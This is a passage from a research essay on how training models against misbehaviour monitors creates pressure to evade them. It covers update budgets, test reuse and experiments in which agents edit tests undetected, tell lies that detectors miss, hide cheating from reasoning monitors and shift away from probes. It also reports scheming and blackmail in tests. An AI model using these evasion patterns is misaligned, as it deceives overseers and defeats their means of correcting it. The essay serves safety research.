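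Returning to the reference model has the largest effect of the measures in the table because it discards the accumulated change. The undetected rate climbs from 0.1% to 0.45% over 30 updates, then drops back. Returning also discards the good changes, and the 900 correct flags a day come back. The company could retrain the reference model on everything it collected, but that would apply much of the earlier pressure again in one large update. Resetting the *reference* to match the current model has the opposite effect because it keeps the accumulated change.

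### A ledger for updates

A company can combine several of these limits in a ledger, a program that checks every proposed update and rejects it if the budget has run out. All training since the reference model has to go through the ledger, whether or not flags prompted it.

```
reference = frozen copy of the starting model
current   = reference
count     = 0

for each proposed update:
    candidate = current model with the update applied
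    step  = KL(candidate, current)      # per whole run
    total = KL(candidate, reference)    # measured, never summed

    if step > MAX_STEP or total > MAX_TOTAL or count >= MAX_UPDATES:
        reject the candidate
        keep current, and stop for a review
    else:
        current = candidate
        count   = count + 1
        save the update's data, step and total
```

The program measures the total KL directly, because adding up the steps could understate it by a factor of 200. However, the measured total falls when an update undoes earlier ones, which may make the limit too loose. An update that moves the model back towards the reference on most tasks could leave room under the limit for a harmful change on a few others. The count of updates never goes down, so it serves as a backstop. Both KL values are estimates from a sample of runs, so a cautious company would compare the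 upper end of each estimate with the limit.

The idea has a precedent in differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. Each published result causes some privacy loss, which counts against a budget. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) contains both rules for adding up. The privacy loss from *k* computations is *k* times the loss from one, while under certain conditions the loss for a group of *s* people is *s*² times the loss for one person. The loss grows only in proportion to the number of computations because each adds its own random noise. Model updates aren't guaranteed to have this independent noise, so a company can add up privacy loss in advance but has to measure KL as training proceeds.

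### What the ledger misses

Some of the monitor's influence reaches the deployed model without changing its weights, for example through verdicts the model sees while it works, such as a blocked command. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that a monitor's earlier verdicts can give a language model enough information to help it evade that monitor. The ledger would not record this influence, because the weights stay the same. A company can reduce it by showing the model fewer verdicts, for instance by ending a run after a serious flag instead of letting the agent try again.

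The other route is through later models. Developers often train a new model partly on outputs from an older one, called the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied three odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Those two came largely from the teacher. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed both traits, but dropping those prompts did not. Filtering out examples that visibly show a trait often works badly too, and Engels and Nanda don't know exactly which examples pass it on. If evasion can spread in the same way, discarding flagged runs from the teacher's data won't reliably stop it, especially when the monitor can't detect the evasion.

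A new model normally gets a new reference model and an empty ledger. Suppose the example agent reaches an undetected rate of 0.45% after 30 updates, and each successor inherits the previous model's rate and goes through 30 updates of its own. The rate would be about 2% at the end of the second generation and 8% at the end of the third, although no ledger would record more than 30 updates. The update count is easy to carry across generations, but KL is awkward to carry over because the new model may have a different size and vocabulary.

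Returning to the reference model may leave the same gap. *Language models transmit behavioral traits through hidden signals in data*, a study published in Nature in April 2026 and covered in Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing*, found that traits passed from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. This generally happened only when both models had the same starting weights or closely matched base models. A reference model and its updated versions are related in this way. A company that returns to the reference model and retrains it on runs from the discarded versions could therefore bring back some of what it meant to remove, even if every run looks clean.

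## Using flags to choose between models instead of training them

A company could avoid some of these problems by using flags only to decide whether a model is good enough to deploy. It would train a candidate without the monitor, then run it on test tasks and count the flags, a check developers call validation. If there were too many flags, it would discard the candidate and train another, either from scratch or from an earlier saved version (a checkpoint). The flags wouldn't change any weights, but they would still affect which model users get, so rejecting candidates would still create some selection pressure for models that avoid flags.

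### Rejecting a model and starting again

The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells an example by Matt MacDermott that supports rejecting flagged models. A developer has many ideas for training an aligned model (one that does what its developers intend), but only 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model pass.

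If the developer penalizes failing the test during training, a model that would have failed can pass after a small change, without becoming aligned. The chance of getting an aligned model therefore probably stays near 10%. This is a guess about what training would do and doesn't follow from the numbers alone.

Suppose the developer leaves the test out of training and keeps trying ideas from the list until a model passes. Of every 1,000 candidates, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Another 90 of the 900 misaligned candidates also pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Because 18% of candidates pass, the developer needs 5.6 training runs on average, which is about 2.5 bits of selection.

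Rejecting models has the same advantage as filtering individual runs, which is that the good and bad candidates that pass stay in their original proportions. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In the example, the test multiplies the odds that a candidate is aligned by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. The final odds are much lower when aligned candidates are rarer or the test is weaker.

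| Aligned candidates | Test | Training runs per pass | Aligned models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% of aligned and 10% of misaligned models pass | 5.6 | 50% |
| 1% | the same | 9.3 | 8% |
| 1% | 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models pass | 2.2 | 2% |
| 10% | two independent tests like the one in the first row | 11 | 90% |

The encouraging result in the last row depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. Running the same test twice could be slightly worse than running it once. If misaligned models pass because of a fixed blind spot in the test, they will pass again, while 10% of the aligned models may fail the second time by chance. The aligned share of the models that pass would then fall from 50% to 47%.

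### When candidates share a flaw

The calculation also assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. In practice, the ideas rest on similar methods and tend to come from the same people, so they may mostly succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until something passes will always get a model, but the chance that it is aligned is 10%, the same as with no test.

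Developers also look at why a candidate failed when choosing what to try next. This can be useful if they learn which methods produce misaligned models and drop them. It can also turn into a slow version of training against the test, in which engineers make the adjustments by hand. A ledger of only accepted updates would leave this out, so the company would also have to log every discarded candidate.

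Training on a test can sometimes work better than reserving it to reject bad candidates. Suppose training made the test useless as a check but raised the share of aligned candidates from 10% to 60%. That would be better than the 50% from rejection. The choice depends on whether training improves the candidates more than it weakens the test, so knowing that a test is easy to get around isn't enough to decide.

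### When removing detectable schemers makes things worse

The trade-off is sharper for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. Suppose a company's training method produces an aligned model with probability *a*, a schemer that the monitor can detect with probability *w*, and a schemer that it can't detect with probability *s*. Training against the monitor eliminates the detectable schemers. If it does nothing else, the probability of an undetectable schemer rises from *s* to *s*/(*a* + *s*), because only aligned models and undetectable schemers remain.

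The hope is that the training generalizes and makes undetectable scheming less likely as well. Let *R* be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. The probability of an undetectable schemer after training is then

*s*/(*s* + *Ra*)

which is no higher than *s* if *s* + *Ra* is at least 1. Since *a*, *w* and *s* add up to 1, this is the same as

*R* ≥ 1 + *w*/*a*

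Suppose the monitor catches scheming in 60% of a company's checkpoints, and the company believes that at most 10% are undetectable schemers. At least 30% are then aligned, so *R* = 3 is enough to keep the risk from rising. If exactly 10% are undetectable schemers, training that doesn't generalize at all (*R* = 1) raises their share to 25%, and training with *R* = 2 raises it to 14%.

Rejecting flagged checkpoints and choosing among the rest is the case where *R* = 1. Compared with picking a checkpoint at random, this raises the chance of deploying an undetectable schemer from 10% to 25% and the chance of deploying an aligned model from 30% to 75%. Many companies would accept that trade if they had to deploy something. The condition on *R* is stricter because it is based only on the danger from undetectable schemers, which makes sense if the company can contain the schemers it catches or decline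 to deploy them.

A higher share of flagged checkpoints calls for more caution about training on the flags, because the more models training has to change, the more could become undetectable schemers instead of aligned models. If undetectable schemers stay at 10%, *R* has to be at least 1.1 when the monitor catches 10% of checkpoints, 3 when it catches 60%, and 9 when it catches 80%. The number of flags matters less than how many checkpoints they come from. The example agent's 900 correct flags a day might all reflect one bad habit in one model, whereas flags on most of the checkpoints from separate training runs would suggest that the training method tends to produce schemers.

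Nobody has a reliable way to measure *R*. A company could train against some monitors and check the result with others, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests doing more generally, but the two groups would need to miss different things. Even then, training might reduce the scheming that the held-out monitors detect without reducing the scheming that no monitor detects. The essay is more open to training away careless work and cheating than to training away scheming, and it recommends that companies generally not deploy a model they have caught scheming.

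### How a test wears out

A test also becomes less reliable with use. Some candidates do well partly because the test happens to contain cases that suit them. If developers build on those candidates, later ones score higher on the test without behaving better elsewhere.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, put a limit on this effect. They consider someone who computes many estimates from the same data, looks at the results and reports one of them. On average, the reported estimate differs from the truth by at most

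σ√(2*I*)

where σ measures how much each estimate varies by chance. *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of estimate and the chance errors in all of them. If someone makes the choice in advance, *I* is zero and there is no bias.

For a misbehaviour rate measured on *n* independent test cases, σ is at most 1/(2√*n*), so the bias is at most √(*I*/(2*n*)). A pass/fail answer carries at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. With 10,000 cases, the bias is therefore at most about 1.9 percentage points after 10 answers and about 5.9 after 100. The bias also depends heavily on how the company uses the answers.

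| Use of 10,000 test cases | Maximum information (nats) | Maximum average bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pass/fail answers, used freely | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 pass/fail answers, used freely | 69 | 5.9 |
| Best score among 100 candidates chosen in advance | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Up to 100 candidates, stopping at the first pass | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 pass/fail answers, at most three of them failures | 12 | 2.5 |

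Developers who can use 100 pass/fail results however they like could end up with any of 2¹⁰⁰ different models. If they stop at the first model that passes, they learn only how many candidates failed, so there are 101 possible outcomes. A test therefore stays useful much longer under strict rejection than under repeated tuning.

These limits are still loose, because the example agent misbehaves in only 1% of runs and a bias of 1.9 percentage points could hide all of its misbehaviour. To guarantee a bias of at most 0.1 percentage points after 10 answers, the company would need about 3.5 million test cases, or 35 days of the agent's traffic.

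The actual bias may be much smaller, because *I* includes only information about chance errors. A candidate that misbehaves in a third of cases will fail on almost any sample, so its failure reveals little about the particular cases in the test. But the formula limits only the average bias. A revised version of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that this approach doesn't guarantee that a large error is unlikely on any one occasion.

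### A test with a budget

Computer scientists have designed tests that limit how much each use reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes one called a reusable holdout. Developers can study one set of data as much as they like, but only a program called Thresholdout has access to a second, hidden set. When developers submit a measurement, the program compares its values on the two sets. If the values are close, the program returns the one from the open set, so the developers learn only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the hidden value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

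The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them draw on the budget. The budget can grow roughly with the square of that size, so doubling the hidden set allows about four times as many disagreements.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with 10,000 random attributes and labels assigned by chance, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label on both the open and the hidden set, which had 10,000 examples each. The classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% with an ordinary hidden set, but stayed close to the true 50% with Thresholdout. The experiment's settings were looser than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover this result.

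A related method, SparseValidate, gives only yes/no answers and limits both the number of questions and the number of failures. It would suit a company that expects most of its updates to pass. With 100 questions and at most three failures, there are 166,751 possible sequences of answers. If a fresh test would give a particular misleading result one time in a billion, the chance of that result after such a sequence is at most about one in 6,000.

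These methods ensure that a result on the hidden cases would hold up on fresh cases of the same kind, judged in the same way, but they don't correct the monitor's blind spots. If the monitor always misses a certain trick, it will miss it in fresh cases too, and rejecting flagged candidates will keep favouring those that use it. A company therefore needs a different monitor or human reviewers to catch such tricks, as well as new test cases to guard against overfitting to the hidden ones.

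### Does reuse do as much harm in practice?

Ordinary reuse of tests has mostly done far less damage than the bounds allow. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly see their scores on a public part of the test data, but a private part determines the winner. In one competition, contestants made 35,247 submissions against 249,344 public cases. Even if each submission had revealed only one bit, the bound would have allowed a bias of 22 percentage points, but the public and private scores matched closely. Across competitions, any overfitting among the best submissions was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy.

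The exceptions had very small or unusual test sets. One competition had only 90 public cases, and another had about 4,000 test cases recorded from seven people. A test for misbehaviour could easily have the second problem, because 10,000 runs built from a dozen scenarios may contain little more independent information than the scenarios themselves.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell noticeably, but the best models on the old tests were still the best on the new ones, and the paper attributes the fall to harder images, not to reuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation for why reuse does so little harm. Models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions are equivalent to far fewer independent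 ones.

Deliberately tuning on the test also has modest effects. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models with different settings and chose the best using either separate validation data or the test itself. On the two image tasks, the two methods gave identical test scores in 41% and 48% of comparisons, nearly always because they had picked the same model. Choosing on the test inflated scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and task in the main results, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly found no overtuning (choosing settings that look better in validation but do worse on new data) in about 60% of tuning runs.

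This evidence is only partly reassuring for monitors. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when accuracy is 80%, but it is as large as the example agent's entire misbehaviour rate. A stable ranking is also of limited use to a company that must decide whether a model is safe enough, not just which of two models is safer.

Tests that report many separate results may also be less robust to reuse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes a common explanation for why reused tests have held up well, which is that developers respond only to clear improvements on the best score so far. With many criteria, a submission can be the best in many ways, so far more submissions count as improvements, and each reveals something about the test. In the worst case, the test size needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a ceiling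 proportional to the square root of the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi confirmed the danger by deliberately attacking four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions. When the attacker received separate feedback on each task, its entry ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when it received only an overall score. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. A company learns more about its agent by testing separately for deception, test tampering and data deletion, but it should probably give its developers only the overall result.

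### Fixing only the loopholes that a monitor finds

Flags also exert some selection pressure when developers use them to find bugs in the training environments (the coding tasks on which an agent practises). At OpenAI, Baker and colleagues fixed such bugs while training continued. The agent had come to use two tricks in nearly every environment: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that caused the tests to be skipped. Both became much rarer soon after the team fixed the bugs that allowed them. The monitor also found tricks that worked only on particular problems, such as decompiling leftover files that contained the reference solution.

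Fixing a bug is safer than penalizing the runs that exploit it. An agent can respond to a penalty by disguising the trick, but once the bug is gone, the trick earns no reward even if it is disguised. Random misses by the monitor also matter much less, because a single flag can be enough to lead engineers to the bug. If a monitor randomly misses 40% of the uses of some trick, the chance that it misses all of the first 20 is about one in 90 million.

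Cheating that the monitor consistently misses is still a problem. Suppose the environments contain 100 loopholes, and the agent exploits ten of them without leaving any sign the monitor can recognize. Fixing the other 90 removes most of the opportunities to cheat, but training can still reward the hidden cheating. Baker and colleagues consider this pressure very slight.

Their researchers had found few coding tricks that the monitor hadn't already flagged. This suggests that the monitor missed few tricks overall, although they call the evidence anecdotal and say they would like to study it more systematically. Engineers could do so by searching a random sample of environments for bugs, including environments where the monitor has never flagged anything.

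## Controlled experiments on training against a monitor

Penalizing the runs that a monitor flags puts much more pressure on a model than fixing loopholes or rejecting candidates does. Several research teams have deliberately applied this pressure in settings where they could tell which outputs really were misbehaviour, so they could measure evasion directly. A company with a live system usually can't do this.

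### A trap for a coding agent

Baker and colleagues gave a coding agent small codebases with failing tests and rewarded it for making every test pass. They told the agent not to edit the tests, but it was able to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the agent's edits to the tests.

The monitor was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, and it read only the agent's reasoning. In a run with no penalty, the agent cheated more and more, and by the halfway point the monitor caught nearly all of it. The agent had become more open about its plans as it cheated more, while the monitor had stayed the same.

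The agent described earlier, which lost its reward when flagged, cheated less by the end of training, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The agent also found more honest solutions throughout training. In a typical evasive run, it considers sensible ways to fix the code, mentions a few files it should check, and then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

For about the first quarter of training, before its undetected cheating rose sharply, the penalized agent produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized agent, even when the unpenalized agent had up to 32 attempts per task. The penalized agent also cheated no more often during this period. Retries would not have helped it later, because it rarely triggered the monitor.

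Another company couldn't adopt a quarter of a training run as its budget, because that figure depends on the length of the run and on how tempting the tasks are.

The experiment may also make evasion look easier than it usually is. The monitor couldn't see the agent's actions, which would have made edits to a test obvious. More complicated cheating may require the agent to reason about it explicitly, although Baker and colleagues expect more capable models to need less of this reasoning.

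### Lies that a detector misses

Cundy and Gleave studied lying instead of cheating, and varied the quality of the monitor. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which an assistant knows something awkward and a user asks about it. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and a lie.

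The researchers used 5% of the conversations to train a probe to detect lies, then used the probe to help label the rest. They scored an undetected lie as 2, the truth as 1 and a detected lie as −1. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights. They used GRPO for this training, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

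The outcome changed sharply at a detector true positive rate of around 70% to 75%. Models trained with detectors below that range lied in over 85% of their answers, while those trained with detectors above 90% were mostly honest. One model trained with a 57% detector lied in 93% of its answers, and one trained with a 95% detector lied in 8%. The original Llama model lied in about 22%.

The rewards alone would put the change at a much lower rate. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average lie earns

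2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

which is less than the truth earns once *t* is above one third. With the 57% detector, the average lie was worth only 0.29, but the model lied anyway because it had learned to tell lies that the detector misses.

The threshold also depends on the reward model. When Cundy and Gleave repeated the experiment with a reward model that was better at telling detected lies from undetected ones, the change to honesty required a true positive rate of about 75%. For this comparison, they put the ordinary reward model's threshold at about 60%, which is lower than their main estimate. With the better reward model, about 90% of answers were lies at a true positive rate of 70%, and about 25% were lies at 88%. Larger models may learn from fewer examples of undetected lies, so they may need a better detector to stay honest.

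### What the KL penalty changed

Cundy and Gleave also varied β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the share fell towards zero as β increased. β made much less difference with a detector that caught about 91% of lies. At the weakest penalty, β = 0.001, the model gave nearly the same vague, cautious answer to everything, with a few words changed to suit the conversation.

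This result doesn't contradict the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty is no better than stopping sooner. They compared models at the same distance from the reference model, while here a heavier penalty kept the model closer to it. Distance matters in both cases, but β sets the penalty for each nat of distance rather than the total number of nats, so a company can't convert a β of 0.05 into a budget.

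The results in which models trained with good detectors were honest are less secure than they look. An undetected lie earns 1 more reward than the truth, so training that found the best balance between reward and the penalty for departing from the reference model would multiply the odds of an undetected lie by *e*^(1/β), or about 22,000 at the default β of 0.1. Even if only one in a thousand of the reference model's answers were an undetected lie, about 96% of answers would be undetected lies after training.

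That didn't happen, and Cundy and Gleave think this is because the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common. Even the better reward model recognized only about 35% of them when the detector's true positive rate was 88%. The incentive to lie remained, so more data or a better reward model could bring the lying back.

False flags may help a model find the gaps in a detector. In the main experiment, a reliable reviewer checked every flagged answer, so truthful answers never lost reward. In a cheaper version, the researchers penalized every flagged answer without review. Early results were similar for most detectors, but lying increased again once the true positive rate passed 90%. To catch over 99% of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers, and penalizing those answers reveals what the detector looks for. The increase in lying depends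 partly on one model that lied far more than the others, so it needs confirmation.

Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend sensitive monitors, even if they raise many false flags, because such monitors suppressed cheating better in their experiments. A company could apply both findings by using a sensitive monitor and having people check its flags before training on them.

### Feedback on the model's own outputs

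The result most relevant to a rate limit came from changing the training method. Cundy and Gleave used the same labels to train a model with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns directly from pairs of answers. With realistic detectors, fewer than 25% of the model's answers were lies. When the detector caught 82% of lies, the model lied in 15% of its answers, and this rate rose only gradually as detectors got worse.

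DPO involved nearly as much training as GRPO, so the amount of training doesn't explain the result. DPO made two passes through roughly 60,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 480 weight updates. GRPO used 150,000 answers in batches of 512, or about 290 rounds with two updates each, for a total of about 580. DPO's learning rate was also twice as high. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't explain the result either. With a 90% detector, the DPO model lied in fewer than 10% of its answers even when β, which sets the strength of that penalty, was close to zero.

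The main difference is that GRPO lets a model search for lies the detector misses. In each round, the model writes eight answers to a question, and training reinforces those that score best. If the detector misses a lie because of its wording, training makes that wording more common, and the model produces variations on it in the next round. Over nearly 300 rounds, the model has many chances to find such wording and refine it.

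DPO trains a model on lies that other models wrote, without scoring the model's own lies. The model can learn that the labels favour lies overall, but it is much harder for it to learn which lies get past the monitor. Its rate of lying roughly followed the labels' overall preference.

The number of rounds may therefore matter as much as total KL. A model fine-tuned once on a fixed batch of corrected runs can end up as far from the reference model as one updated hundreds of times on the results of its own attempts, as in a fast loop like Composer's. This is a reason to cap the number of updates as well as the KL.

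The evidence for this is indirect because GRPO and DPO differ in more than the source of their answers. GRPO also relies on a separate reward model that can generalize to new lies. Repeating DPO several times, with new answers from the latest model each time, would better test whether the rounds themselves cause the evasion.

### Evasion that spreads to other monitors

Wong and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by replacing the test function with its own. Each run had 400 rounds of 256 answers, and they repeated every run ten times with the data in a different order. Most runs with ordinary penalties from a probe or a language-model judge still ended with the model cheating.

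Simple tricks fooled the judge. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of cheating answers without a monitor and in 29% with one, and printed test results with reassuring labels rose from 5% to 21%. These tricks also fooled judges that were not used in training. In three of the runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30–34%. A held-out monitor is therefore a poor check if it is another language model with similar weaknesses.

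A monitor of the model's reasoning may not be independent either. In one set of experiments, researchers gave Qwen3-4B a puzzle and a file that checked its answers. They had altered the expected answer so that honest solutions would fail, and the model could pass only by reading the answer from the file or editing the file. A judge penalized the model when the short explanations accompanying its commands mentioned reading the file. The judge did not see the commands or the reasoning.

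After 10,000 episodes (attempts at a puzzle), the model mentioned reading the file less often in its explanations and also in its reasoning. It often read the file and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't. The pass rate averaged 82.6%, 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the pass rate reached 87%, but the reasoning revealed even less, and the penalty that the judge would have given it fell to 0.05.

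The researchers suggest two possible causes. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the explanations, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. Second, innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking explanation more likely, so training reinforces both. In a simpler test that penalized a single word, using one model for the reasoning and another for the answer sometimes prevented the effect, but the results varied a lot.

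A company that penalizes only visible behaviour, and keeps its reasoning monitor out of training as an independent check, could therefore still damage that check. A model's reasoning can also change for reasons other than the monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models for 800 steps with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. They then tested how well another model could tell from the reasoning whether a planted hint had influenced the answer.

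The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. It rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the best further change ranged from a gain of 0.09 to a loss of 0.04. If a company's reasoning monitor improves early in training and then gets slightly worse, ordinary reinforcement learning could be the cause. The company would need a comparison run without the penalty to find out.

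### When the penalty conflicts with the task

Pressure on reasoning does not always make it less open. In 2026, researchers proposed predicting the effect before training by asking whether reasoning that satisfies the monitor can still accurately describe the work that the task rewards.

If a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests by any means and penalized for reasoning about cheating, the two incentives conflict, and the agent earns the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. Rewarding the agent for writing all its reasoning in capital letters causes no conflict, because it can still write in capitals that it is about to cheat. Rewarding sound reasoning steps can even help, since it pushes the agent towards reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

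The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks: writing code with a hidden flaw and tracking a series of coin flips. The reasoning became much harder to monitor when the rewards conflicted, but stayed easy to monitor when they didn't. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty caused a conflict because the model switched to abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking.

Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize. Models seem to have a strong tendency to reason openly, which training has to overcome. This may partly explain why the penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment worked well at first, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

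If the framework is right, the tolerable amount of training depends heavily on the tasks. A company could allow more training on tasks that the agent can complete honestly and less on tasks where cheating is the only way to succeed. Wong and colleagues' results on easier problems fit this. Without a monitor, all of their runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on easy ones. When cheating appeared on the easy problems, it started about 70 steps later on average than on the hard ones.

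### Training against probes

A model can evade a probe without changing its outputs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes that stay fixed during training with probes that the researchers refit after every step. Training used 16 prompts per step and ran for 50 steps to reduce harmful answers and 30 steps to reduce lying.

The fixed probes failed quickly. Within the first five training steps, or about 80 answers, harmful answers were already moving toward what the probe classified as safe. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. The small number of steps and answers understates the training pressure, because the method calculated how each weight affected the probe's score and adjusted the weights accordingly, which uses much more information than a penalty on flags provides.

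With refitted probes, harmful answers became much less common, and the honesty score of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. After training, a new probe could recognize harmful text about as well as before. The researchers refitted the probes on the same labelled examples each time, so keeping a probe current required no labels beyond the initial set.

The improved behaviour was sometimes odd. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced broken text instead of a refusal. The study also used a KL penalty, with weights from 4 to 16. The penalty applied only to harmless conversations and measured KL in the opposite direction from the budgets here, so the weights are little help in estimating how many nats a company could allow.

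Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also found that training against probes can work with some methods, and that using many probes at once adds little if developers retrain the probe afterwards. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a probe as a reward in reinforcement learning and reports 58% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in a model with 12 billion weights. Part of that reduction came from running the probe while the model answers, rather than from training. The probe still worked as a monitor after training.

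Wong and colleagues got worse results with probes that they didn't update. Their model first found ways to cheat that the probe already missed. Its internal activity shifted to avoid the probe only after cheating had become common. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them prevented this shift, but the model still cheated in ways that the probe had missed from the start. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

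A low rate of cheating didn't guarantee that the probe still worked. One probe, trained on cheating from three earlier runs of the same task, suppressed cheating in new runs, but the model's internal activity still shifted away from this probe about as much as it had from the ordinary one. A company in this position would see good behaviour and have little warning that its monitor was becoming less reliable.

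### What the experiments leave open

The experiments applied very different amounts of training, and the amount alone doesn't explain the results.

| Experiment | Amount of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | One run | Better for the first quarter, then hidden cheating |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | 150,000 answers in about 290 rounds | Over 85% lies with weak detectors, mostly honest with strong ones |
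| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | Two passes through about 60,000 fixed pairs | Under 25% lies with realistic detectors |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | 102,400 answers in 400 rounds | Cheating in most runs with ordinary monitors |
| Penalty on explanations only | 10,000 or 40,000 episodes | Reasoning also became less open |
| Fixed probes | Up to 800 answers in 50 rounds | Rapid evasion |
| Refitted probes | Up to 800 answers in 50 rounds | Better behaviour, still detectable |

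The quality of the monitor can matter more than the amount of training. Wong and colleagues also trained their model to write short biographies, with a reward that gave too much weight to detail, and it learned to invent facts. Using a basic judge as the monitor made no difference over 200 rounds of training, but the same number of rounds with a more capable judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier subjects almost completely stopped the model from inventing facts.

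How much a rate limit would help depends on whether evasion is driven by the number of answers or the number of rounds. The largest experiment in the table used 150,000 of the model's own answers, which is a day and a half of traffic for the example system. If evasion depends on answers, a limit of one update a week achieves little, because a single update could draw on 700,000 runs. The same limit is very strong if evasion depends on rounds, because the 290 to 400 rounds in the larger experiments would take five to eight years, compared with two to three months at Composer's pace. This comparison is rough, since a round in these experiments made only one or two small changes to the weights and a production update may make many.

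None of these experiments varies the frequency of updates or the number of flags on its own. Wong and colleagues came closest by varying the threshold, since a lower threshold produced more flags. But changing the threshold also changed the monitor's errors. From the highest threshold to the lowest, their probe's true positive rate on the coding task rose from 13% to 88%, and its false positive rate rose from under 1% to about 40%. Any difference in the results could have come from this change in errors rather than from the number of flags.

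A direct test would train several copies of an agent on the same number of graded runs and to the same final KL, but in one, ten or several hundred rounds. It would need a trap like the one Baker and colleagues used, so that researchers could count the cheating the monitor misses. To isolate the effect of the number of flags, they could keep the rounds and the monitor fixed and train on different random shares of the flagged runs. They would have to adjust the penalty for each flag to keep the average penalty for cheating the same, or they would be testing a lighter penalty instead of fewer flags.

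## Accidental training on monitored reasoning at AI companies

Some of the best evidence from full-scale training comes from mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally given the programs that set a model's reward access to its chain of thought. Rewarding a model based on its reasoning puts the same sort of pressure on that reasoning as training on flags from a reasoning monitor, so these incidents help show how much of this pressure does harm.

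### A small run with a direct penalty

Google's incident was the smallest and had the clearest result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not meant for a released model, with a penalty for hacks (shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly). The model's reasoning was mistakenly included in the penalty's input. Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while the share of hacks not mentioned there rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. There was no similar drop in these words in a comparable run where the input excluded the reasoning, so including it probably caused the drop.

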